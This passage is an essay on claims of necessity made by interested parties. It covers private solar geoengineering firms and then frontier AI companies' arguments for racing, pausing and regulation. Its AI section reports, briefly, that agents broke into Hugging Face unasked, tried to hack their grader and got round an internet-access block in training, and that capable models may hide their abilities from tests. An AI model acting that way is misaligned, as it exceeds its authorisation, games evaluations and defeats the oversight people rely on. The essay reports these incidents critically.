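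People disagree about whether killing a laboratory mouse is wrong, so the norm in the mouse experiment may have been too weak to stop anyone, which would explain why its result was different. Together the two studies suggest that the argument that someone else will do it anyway persuades people mostly when they have not already agreed that the act is wrong. Few people would defend selling children by saying that another dealer would do it. People have rarely had time to form a norm about a new technology, which is when they are most likely to hear this argument.

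### Moral conviction and fair procedure

Moral conviction, like money, can make people careless about who else gets a say. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures it by asking people how closely an opinion is connected to their basic sense of right and wrong. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (2001), she and David Houston had participants read about a man accused of murder. In some versions the state executed him after a full trial, and in others a vigilante killed him before the trial. Participants thought his death fairer if it followed a trial when the evidence left his guilt unclear, but about equally fair either way when he was clearly guilty.

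She and Elizabeth Mullen found something similar in a real dispute. Elián González was a Cuban boy whose mother drowned while taking him to Florida in 1999. His relatives in Miami wanted him to stay, but armed federal agents seized him the following April, and he went back to Cuba with his father. The researchers surveyed Americans before the raid, after it and after the boy's return. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged its fairness mainly by whether they got the result they wanted, and their earlier views of the procedure's fairness made little difference.

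A third study, with Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle, concerned the Supreme Court's 2006 decision to leave in place Oregon's law on doctor-assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the court less to decide the issue and were less willing to accept its decision as final.

These studies are mostly surveys, and approving of a vigilante on a questionnaire is very different from becoming one. People with strong convictions are also sometimes right to override procedure, as Harriet Tubman was. But the findings matter for claims of necessity because an actor who is certain that its plan will prevent a catastrophe may see the question of who gave it the right to decide as a distraction, and may be most impatient with outside review when other people have the most to lose.

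### How much an interested person's sincerity is worth

None of these experiments can show that a particular leader is biased. Most participants were students or members of the public, playing for a few dollars or euros. People might take more care when millions of lives are at stake, or they might have stronger reasons to deceive themselves, and we can't tell which from an experiment with a €50 prize. The results are also averages, so we can't tell from a 7-point gap between two groups of debaters which debaters changed their minds. Outside experiments, nobody assigns people roles at random. Someone who runs a dangerous project may have thought it necessary before they had any stake in it, and joined for that reason.

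The experiments support giving less weight to a sincere belief when the believer stands to gain from it. How much less depends on how often the person would hold the belief if it were false. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being necessary. A disinterested expert would believe it necessary 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it were not. If this expert believes the plan is necessary, the chance that it is rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. Now suppose the person in charge would sincerely believe it necessary 95% of the time if it were, and 70% of the time if it were not. That person's belief raises the chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

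With the same made-up figures, if the person in charge concludes that the plan is unnecessary, the chance that this is correct is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. People who give up a project they had strong reasons to continue, as Rotblat did, are therefore worth listening to, although they can also be wrong.

In the calculation, learning of the motive reduced the weight of the belief, but the belief still counted slightly in the plan's favour. A motive therefore gives no reason to think that the plan is unnecessary. Once the person in charge gives an argument, outsiders no longer have to rely on what that person believes. If a shipowner offers only his own certainty that his ship is sound, his interest in the voyage is a good reason to doubt him. If he produces a surveyor's report with measurements of every timber, anyone can repeat the measurements and get the same results, whether or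 not he is greedy. His critics may also have motives, such as a rival ship to fill, but those motives aren't evidence that the hull is rotten.

Most real arguments for a dangerous plan fall between these two. They combine facts that outsiders can check with estimates that outsiders can't, and the person making the argument has chosen which facts to mention. A report on a ship can be accurate about every timber it covers and still leave out the worst ones. Knowing what the owner wanted to find suggests which parts of the ship to inspect first.

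## Private solar geoengineering and the consent of those exposed

People who stand to gain from a dangerous plan tend to misjudge its risks, and two private companies now stand to gain from cooling the planet. Make Sunsets releases small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons for paying customers. Stardust Solutions is developing a reflective particle that it hopes governments will buy. Neither has changed the climate, but a full-scale programme would affect everyone alive, and nobody could opt out.

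### How reflecting sunlight would cool the planet

A large volcanic eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. The gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect some sunlight into space. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the average global temperature fell by a little over half a degree Celsius, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026). The cooling faded as the droplets fell out of the air. In the best-known form of solar geoengineering, aircraft could produce a similar effect for as long as they kept releasing reflective particles.

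The particles would offset greenhouse gases imperfectly, because they work only while the sun is shining, whereas greenhouse gases trap heat day and night in every season. The particles also tend to reduce rainfall, because sunlight drives much of the evaporation that feeds it. Even if the average temperature returned to its old level, some places would still be wetter, drier, warmer or cooler than before. As Infostart notes, a change that suits one region could bring floods, drought or failed harvests to another. Some climate models suggest that a moderate dose would bring most regions closer to their old climate, so there might be few losers, but nobody can yet say with confidence who they would be.

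Carbon dioxide would also keep building up while the particles masked the warming it causes. If a war or financial collapse stopped the flights after several decades, that warming would arrive very quickly. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes this danger, known as "termination shock". People not yet born could inherit a programme that they never chose and could not safely stop.

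### Make Sunsets and its balloons

In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur who had got the idea from a science fiction novel, launched two balloons of sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico. He told MIT Technology Review (*A startup says it’s begun releasing particles into the atmosphere*, 2022) that he had not asked any government or scientific agency for approval, and that he mainly wanted to confirm he could do it. That December, in *Actively Launching* (2022), he announced to an online group that the public could buy "cooling credits" to pay for more flights. He also offered to help other people start launching, and was particularly interested in equatorial islands whose existence climate change threatens. When members of the group asked for details of the first flights, he guessed that the balloons had held several grams and said he could not be certain that they had reached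 the stratosphere.

Iseman argues that only solar geoengineering can realistically cool the Earth within our lifetimes, and that every day of delay causes needless harm.

The company has since moved its launches to California. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports that it has released more than 140 kg of sulphur dioxide from more than 160 balloons since February 2023, and that more than 870 people have bought credits. The company says that each gram offsets the warming from about a tonne of carbon dioxide for one year, but no experiment has confirmed this. Even if it is true, 140 kg would offset one year of warming from about two minutes of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Pinatubo released roughly a hundred million times as much sulphur dioxide.

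Releases this small probably harm nobody, but they do not prevent a disaster either, so Iseman cannot argue that their direct effects make them necessary. He has a better argument if they make larger programmes more likely, as he hopes. But they could also make such programmes less likely, and some researchers complain that the launches have made careful work harder by provoking governments into restricting the whole field.

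### Stardust and its secret particle

Three Israeli physicists, two of them former government nuclear physicists, founded Stardust in 2023. The company has $75 million in funding, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) explains that Stardust plans to patent its particle and sell the technology to governments, which would decide whether to use it. Meyer (2025) reported that Stardust hoped to make solar geoengineering possible by the start of the next decade, and that its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, had promised not to deploy it until governments gave permission.

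Stardust therefore makes a more modest claim than Make Sunsets. It says governments may one day need to cool the planet and should have a safe method ready if they do. In Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), Yedvab compares this with the drug industry, where companies develop products and independent bodies decide whether to approve them. But drug regulators already exist, while no regulator has the job of approving a change to the world's sunlight. Patients can also refuse an approved drug.

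Stardust's investors will make money only if somebody eventually buys the technology, as SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust* acknowledges. The company's research may still be good, but it has a financial reason to find that the particle is safe and that governments need it.

Stardust has given outsiders little to check. In early 2026 it published guiding principles and a 14-page paper on safety standards, which it offered as a basis for discussion, according to E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. It still had not said what its particle was made of. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on solar geoengineering governance, said in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that a company could not keep its particle secret and claim to be transparent. Yedvab said Stardust would disclose the composition and publish its scientific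 work over the following months.

Reports about outdoor tests also conflict. Yedvab said there would be no field tests until specific rules existed, but IO+ reported that the first outdoor experiments could begin in April 2026. Marianna Linz, a stratospheric physicist, told SRM360 that she understood "contained" experiments were about to start. These accounts may be consistent if a contained experiment releases nothing into the open air. The company could have cleared this up by publishing its plans.

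### How governments have responded

Mexico moved to block solar geoengineering experiments after news of the first balloons, according to ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026). The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, has called geoengineering a "terrible idea". He said in The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* that a larger release would be a clearer case of a possible Clean Air Act violation. Florida and Tennessee have banned the practice, and a congressman has introduced a bill to ban it nationwide.

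The closest thing to a worldwide rule is a 2010 decision in which the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision, reproduced in the campaigner Roguski's *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (2026), exempts only small scientific studies in a controlled setting, after an assessment of their effects. Make Sunsets' sale of credits for open-air releases does not look like such a study, though the company could reply that a few kilograms do not affect biodiversity. The United States has never joined the convention.

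By late 2026 the field was growing faster than the rules governing it. In October more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate and remained deeply divided over funding, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from these technologies. Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that Make Sunsets was still operating in December, with enough cash for 13 months.

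### The risk of doing nothing

Defenders of geoengineering reply that refusing to cool the planet also puts people at risk. Heatwaves, floods and crop failures kill people who never agreed to a warmer climate, many of them in poor countries that produced very little of the carbon dioxide. The United Nations now accepts that warming can no longer be limited to 1.5 degrees. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap News that existing policy could no longer lead to a safe future.

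This is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaving the atmosphere alone is the safe choice. It also exposes a double standard. A government that lets its power stations add to global warming has not asked people in other countries for permission, so it cannot consistently make lack of permission its only objection to someone else cooling the planet.

The danger of warming does not make a private company the right one to act. The weakest part of the case for letting one act is the assumption that there is no better alternative. Publicly funded research with open results is one, and it can go alongside cutting emissions and preparing for hotter weather. A company that objects that universities are too slow would have to show that its own work is faster, and reliable enough to justify keeping it secret.

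Many people also think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. A company whose particles dry out a valley has caused the drought, but it would not have caused a heatwave by declining to release them. A country with high emissions cannot make this distinction as easily, because it is helping to cause the heatwave. It may have a stronger reason than any company to consider cooling, but it can also reduce harm more directly by cutting its emissions.

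### Weitzman's free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive, and every country benefits when others do it, so each is tempted to do too little. Economists call this free riding. In a 2015 article, the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that solar geoengineering could create the opposite problem, which he called the free-driver problem. Reflecting sunlight might be so cheap that a single state that believed it was in danger could do it alone, and whoever wanted the most cooling would set the level for everyone.

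Suppose five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. Any of them can add particles, but none can remove them. If the fourth country provides 0.8 degrees, the fifth adds another 0.7. The result is 1.5 degrees whatever the other four do. If we measure each country's loss by how far the result is from what it wanted, the losses total 4.5. They would total only 2.1 at 0.5 degrees, the level that a majority vote would produce.

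The five countries may disagree without any of them being mistaken. Sharing evidence can greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse, but these countries could agree on every fact and still want different climates.

Weitzman proposed that states decide by supermajority, a vote that requires more than a simple majority, on the assumption that too much cooling may be worse than too little. Suppose that in the example each degree of unwanted cooling does three times as much harm as a degree of missing cooling. The total harm is then lowest at 0.2 degrees. A rule that raises the level of cooling only while at least three-quarters of the countries want more would stop there, because four of the five want to go from 0 to 0.2 degrees, but only three want to go further.

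The free driver may be more constrained than the model assumes. A useful programme would need aircraft flying for decades, and other states could detect them and respond with sanctions or threats to shoot them down. A small country could hardly continue against the wishes of the great powers, though a great power, or a group of countries under its protection, might be able to.

### Who gains and who loses

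The free driver imposes its own preference on everyone else. A second problem arises when an actor collects the gains from an act and other people suffer most of the losses. Suppose an act has a 90% chance of gaining 100, all of it for the actor, and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, of which the actor bears 10 and everyone else bears 990. The actor's expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, and everyone else's expected loss is 0.1 × 990 = 99. The act looks excellent to the actor, but it does more harm than good on average because the expected total is −10.

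The chance of disaster hardly affects the actor's choice. The act is worse than doing nothing once that chance is above 1 in 11 (about 9%), but an actor who cared only about its own share would go ahead as long as the chance was below 10 in 11 (about 91%).

The table shows what happens if the gains or losses fall differently.

| Arrangement | Actor expects | Everyone else expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
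| Actor keeps the whole gain and bears 10 of the loss | +89 | −99 | −10 |
| Actor keeps 10 of the gain and bears 10 of the loss | +8 | −18 | −10 |
| Actor keeps a tenth of the gain and bears a tenth of the loss | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| Actor keeps the whole gain and must pay for the whole loss | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Actor must pay for the whole loss but has only 200 | +70 | −80 | −10 |

Sharing the gains makes the act less unfair, but it does not stop an actor that still escapes most of the loss. Even if everyone else received the whole gain of 100, their expected result would be 90 − 99, or −9. Making the actor pay for the loss does stop it, because the actor's expected result is then the same as the total. The shipowner in Duluth had to pay for the dock for this reason. But the rule fails when the damage is larger than the actor's wealth, because the actor escapes whatever it cannot pay. Neither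 Make Sunsets nor Stardust could pay for a failed monsoon. Make Sunsets had about half a million dollars in December 2026, and Stardust's investors can lose no more than they put in.

An actor that sincerely underestimates the danger will also go ahead, even if it must cover the whole loss. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 10%, it expects a net gain of 98 − 20 = 78. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because an insurer would set the price by its own estimate of the risk. At 10%, full cover would cost at least 100, more than the 90 the actor can expect to gain. If no insurer would sell the cover, other people would learn something about the risk.

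Somebody would still have to prove that the particles caused the damage. Droughts also happen naturally, and scientists could often say only that the cooling had made a particular drought more likely. A fund could instead pay farmers whenever rainfall fell below an agreed level, whatever the cause, as some crop insurance already does.

### Asking everyone's permission

Payment can leave people no worse off without giving them any say. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however useful the operation would be. If the same rule applied to geoengineering, any one of the world's eight billion people could stop it by refusing. Hansson argued in 2006 that a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because individuals would be unable to opt out. Häggström reports this argument and mentions two other philosophers who have considered consent outside medicine, Varelius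 in 2008 and Wong, who discussed geoengineering, in 2016.

Giving everyone exposed a veto would block almost every large project, and a veto protects people only if refusing leaves them reasonably safe. A patient who refuses surgery keeps the body they had. But suppose a farmer refuses cooling because she fears drought, while an islander refuses further warming because the sea is rising. Each refuses a danger that someone else would impose, and no policy can respect both refusals, so requiring everyone's consent cannot settle whether to cool the planet.

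Despite this objection, consent must still be informed. Even people who would like a cooler planet cannot give informed consent to a particle whose composition they do not know. Stardust can meet this requirement by publishing its work, without asking each of the world's eight billion people for consent.

### What each person could reasonably reject

The contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses reasonable rejection as its test rather than actual consent. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so small benefits to millions cannot outweigh a terrible harm to one person.

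The result depends on whether people judge the principle before or after they know what happens to them. Suppose each of a million people has a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying in a heatwave. Cooling would reduce that to 1 in 1,000 but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a drought. If nobody can tell where the drought will strike, everyone's combined risk of dying from heat or drought falls by about a third. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject the plan beforehand.

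Suppose the cooling causes a drought that kills about 1,000 people but saves roughly 2,000 others from dying of heat. Each drought victim has the strongest complaint a person can have, and each person saved would have had an equally strong complaint against doing nothing. Comparing one person with another therefore gives a tie, and contractualists disagree about whether the larger number saved may break the tie. If the benefit were only cooler summers, the drought victims would clearly have the stronger complaint. But judging plans by the complaints people have after the outcome forbids far too much, because it would also rule out air travel, in which some passengers will certainly die so that millions of others can save time.

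Judging beforehand has the opposite fault, because an actor can pass the test by staying ignorant. Suppose a better forecast leaves the plan and the number of deaths unchanged, but shows that all the drought deaths will fall in one district of 10,000 people. Their chance of dying would rise from 0.3% to about 10%, and they could clearly reject the plan. Under the test, an actor who made this forecast would have to stop, but one who launched without it would wrong nobody. The best reply is to count whatever the actor could have learned with reasonable effort, as with the survey of Clifford's ship. That removes the incentive to avoid forecasts, but it does not help the victims of a drought that nobody could have predicted.

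### Risks in exchange for other risks

Another approach would allow geoengineering only as part of a fair exchange of risks, like the one among drivers, who all endanger one another. A private company offers no such exchange, since a farmer in Niger cannot expose the owners of a Californian company to comparable danger and receives nothing in return for the danger they create. Governments could try to build a fairer exchange by requiring countries that stand to gain from the cooling to guarantee food and money, before it starts, to countries that stand to lose.

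But rich countries caused much of the warming, so they may owe the farmer protection from it whether or not she accepts the risk of drought. If they offer her cooler weather in return for taking that risk, they may be offering something they already owe her. Poor countries also have little power to reject a bad offer if the alternative is to face the heat without help.

### Deciding together

For AI, Häggström asks for majority consent through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. The same requirement would suit geoengineering, and it would take the decision away from those who would profit from it.

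No electorate covers the whole world, however. Stardust promises to leave the decision to governments, but it would need only one government as a customer. If that government acted alone, its voters might have agreed, but the farmer in Niger would have no more say than if the company had released the particles itself. Most people who would suffer if the cooling suddenly ended have not been born, so they could not vote either.

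A worldwide vote could still be unjust to those who lost it. If 60 countries each gained 1 unit of benefit from cooling and 40 each lost 10, a majority would approve a plan whose harms exceeded its benefits by 340 units. Weitzman's three-quarters rule would block this plan, but it could also let a quarter of the world's countries block cooling that the rest urgently needed. A high threshold would be easier to defend if the countries that stood to lose could negotiate for protection before the vote, and if the programme had to set aside money to pay for it before the first flight. The people of the dry district could still be outvoted, but they would have had a chance to object and would have a claim to help if the rains failed.

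## AI companies that build what they call dangerous

Stardust says it will leave the decision to governments. The companies that build the most advanced AI have mostly gone ahead without asking, although the people who run them say it could kill everyone. Häggström reports that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk at 10 to 25%. In May that year, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

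They also expect enormous benefits. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a cure from a slower and more careful developer would also save lives, if somewhat later. They usually explain why their own companies should be at the front by pointing to what others would do in their place.

### Promises and distrust

OpenAI set out its reasons in a 2018 charter. It wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to benefit everyone. It thought it had to build the most capable AI itself to influence what happened, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

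The charter also promised that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Few actors who make a necessity claim have offered to help a competitor succeed first.

OpenAI mentioned the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it also cited its cap on investors' returns as a protection against reckless racing. It has since removed the cap. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Altman's *Our principles* (2026) contains no promise to help a rival. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

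The promise was bound to be hard to trigger, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough, and people in this industry rarely trust one another to be careful. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and people who distrusted OpenAI went on to found Anthropic and then xAI, Elon Musk's company. Each group's distrust may have been justified, but there are now four companies instead of one, and each can cite the other three as its reason to hurry.

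Anthropic has argued most openly for building AI despite the danger. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its decision to build it a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

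The bet depends on four beliefs: that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, that this company will build it more safely than its rivals, that a company at the frontier can influence the others, and that it would not help if only this company stopped. Any of the four companies could make the same argument, but they can't all be right that they are safer than their rivals.

### Is this builder safer?

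It seems that no single company could prevent powerful AI by declining to build it. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind.

It is much harder to show that one builder is safer than another. The companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons, and have rules about what to do with the results. Häggström identifies three problems with this approach: no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, a capable model may hide what it can do, and the testers have to use the model before they know whether using it is safe. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to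 copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. OpenAI released the model and no disaster followed, but that is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

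All of this could be true even if Anthropic is the safest company in the industry. Being safer than a rival is a low standard if the rival is very dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for what AI might do for us, and Häggström expects some readers to find even that shockingly high. Hubinger's figure for the whole industry is more than five times as large.

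### Does leading buy influence?

Anthropic defends building what it calls dangerous by arguing that it makes its rivals safer too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and publishes its methods, and other companies copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

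There is some evidence that other AI companies follow Anthropic's lead on safety. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google followed in May 2024. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. We can't tell how much of this Anthropic caused, since the other companies faced the same risks and public pressure.

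A new company's influence also has to outweigh the danger it adds. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.90³, or 27.1%. A fourth company then joins with a risk of only 6%, and its good example brings the others down to 8% each. The chance is now 1 − (0.92³ × 0.94), or 26.8%, so cutting every rival's risk by a fifth has barely made up for the newcomer's own. If competition from the newcomer also makes the others hurry, so that their risk falls only to 8.5%, the total is 28.0%, which is higher than before the newcomer joined, even though it is the safest of the four.

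Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026) focuses on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right, a race for safety isn't worth drawing everyone into a race for capability too, and Anthropic could have had much of its influence from second place.

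### From "untenable" to pacing

The belief that there was no alternative changed a good deal during 2026. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop. He thought the democracies could at most deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to work a little more carefully.

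In February Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise. Its earlier policy had required certain safeguards at each level of capability, and the company had committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic warns in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

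Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, so it could have foreseen the problem. But it may have hoped others would make the same promise, then learned that they would not. A defender of the change argued that a rigid promise had distorted the company's planning, and that regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals would achieve more. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's promises were worth anything.

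By June, Amodei was asking for laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his call for mandatory tests of whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", a phrase Amodei later used in his titles.

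That same month a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack the program grading them. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

Amodei's September essay gave this attack as one of two reasons for changing course. The other was that since about the summer AI had been improving much faster, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He now wrote that "we must slow the pace" and proposed three steps:

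- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it does what it says.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and embedded evaluators have since begun work there. Banks already accept something similar from their regulators. The evaluators matter to the whole plan because a company that fears its rivals will cheat has little reason to keep an agreement nobody can check.

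OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round a block on internet access during training. In November OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and asked every leading company to say the same. It proposed that companies agree on capability levels that none would exceed without proving that its safeguards were good enough. It suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

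On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

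### How much slowing the argument allows

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial. It would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. A company can therefore slow down alone and stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. February's argument that pausing alone is futile applies to a long halt but not to a short delay, and Anthropic's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a broader reading of it.

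A short delay may not be enough. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, so his plan requires either an agreement with China or chip controls that hold China back for longer. He wants both, but the controls may make China less willing to agree.

He also defends having opposed a pause in 2023. He says the models of the time were too weak to learn much from, and that studying them to understand today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but three more years would have helped anyone trying to write a law, train inspectors or negotiate with China. Political institutions move very slowly, as Amodei writes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

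### Evidence or interest

Amodei could say that he followed the evidence. In January he wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The attack on Hugging Face was evidence of that kind, and he acted on it within about two months. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should behave as if this one had happened to it, when he could have blamed OpenAI's carelessness and carried on.

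His other reason, that AI was speeding up its own development, was less new. He had already written about this in January, adding that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without people. He still thought a substantial slowdown untenable then, so the acceleration alone does not explain why he changed his mind.

Anthropic also had a good deal of money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A company acting purely in its own interest might do as Anthropic did, dropping a promise that bound only itself and later asking for a rule that bound its rivals too. A company that sincerely believed restraint works only when everyone joins in would also do this, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's actions which explanation is right.

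The delay in training is stronger evidence, because it binds only Anthropic and no incident forced it. Meanwhile, Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October. A company interested only in its own profits would probably not have chosen to fall behind then, unless it valued its reputation for safety more than keeping up. But outsiders have only the company's word for its reasons, six weeks is not long, and Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If Anthropic extended the delay in January because its safety work had fallen short, that would be much stronger evidence.

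The same test leads to a similar answer for OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. This probably means little, since the mission sentence in the 2018 charter did not contain the word either. The loss of the cap on returns matters more, because OpenAI had offered the cap as a reason to trust it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes a related complaint about the 2026 principles, which also support OpenAI's enormous spending on computers. Yet OpenAI's pauses involved some sacrifice, and they followed incidents that gave it good reason to stop. Like Anthropic, it then asked for common rules under which caution would require less sacrifice.

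Google and xAI have said less that outsiders can examine. Musk replied "Dario is right" to the September essay, and xAI has raised $20 billion to build faster. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. A company that says little about the danger can't be accused of contradicting itself, but it puts the same people at risk and needs the same justification.

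So both explanations are probably partly true. The companies' leaders seem to have noticed real evidence, and they responded mainly in ways that would not seriously harm their companies.

### Could anything prove the argument wrong?

Some critics say the companies' argument fits whatever happens. If rivals are reckless, a careful company must stay ahead of them. If rivals become more careful, its influence is working, so it must still stay ahead. Accusations of self-interest can have the same fault. People say a leading company that asks for a slowdown wants to protect its lead, and a trailing company that asks for one wants to catch up.

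The best defence against this criticism is a stop condition that outsiders can check. The table shows what the two most outspoken companies have offered.

| Statement | What would make the company stop | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to building AGI first | Partly, but OpenAI judges who is careful |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | A model is about to reach a set level before its safeguards are ready | Largely, if the company reports its tests honestly |
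| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely | No |
| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | Going on would mean giving up human control | Not until somebody sets the thresholds |

Anthropic's old policy was the easiest of these to check, and the company gave it up. In his sentence about stopping, Amodei names a belief but no fact that would lead to it. Hubinger has already said that the company has no plan for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Amodei can correctly reply that an unsolved problem may still be solvable, but that would be true at every stage until the last. Both companies now propose thresholds that would bind everyone, but neither has suggested a number.

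### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race isn't in the interest even of the countries that might win it. They think racing makes catastrophe more likely, partly because it gives safety researchers less time and partly because a country that expects to lose may do something desperate. Winning may also bring less than people hope, since a lead in AI might not let one country dominate the rest. They think international cooperation could secure most of the same benefits at much lower risk. Each of these claims is uncertain, but someone who wants to race has to reject nearly all of them.

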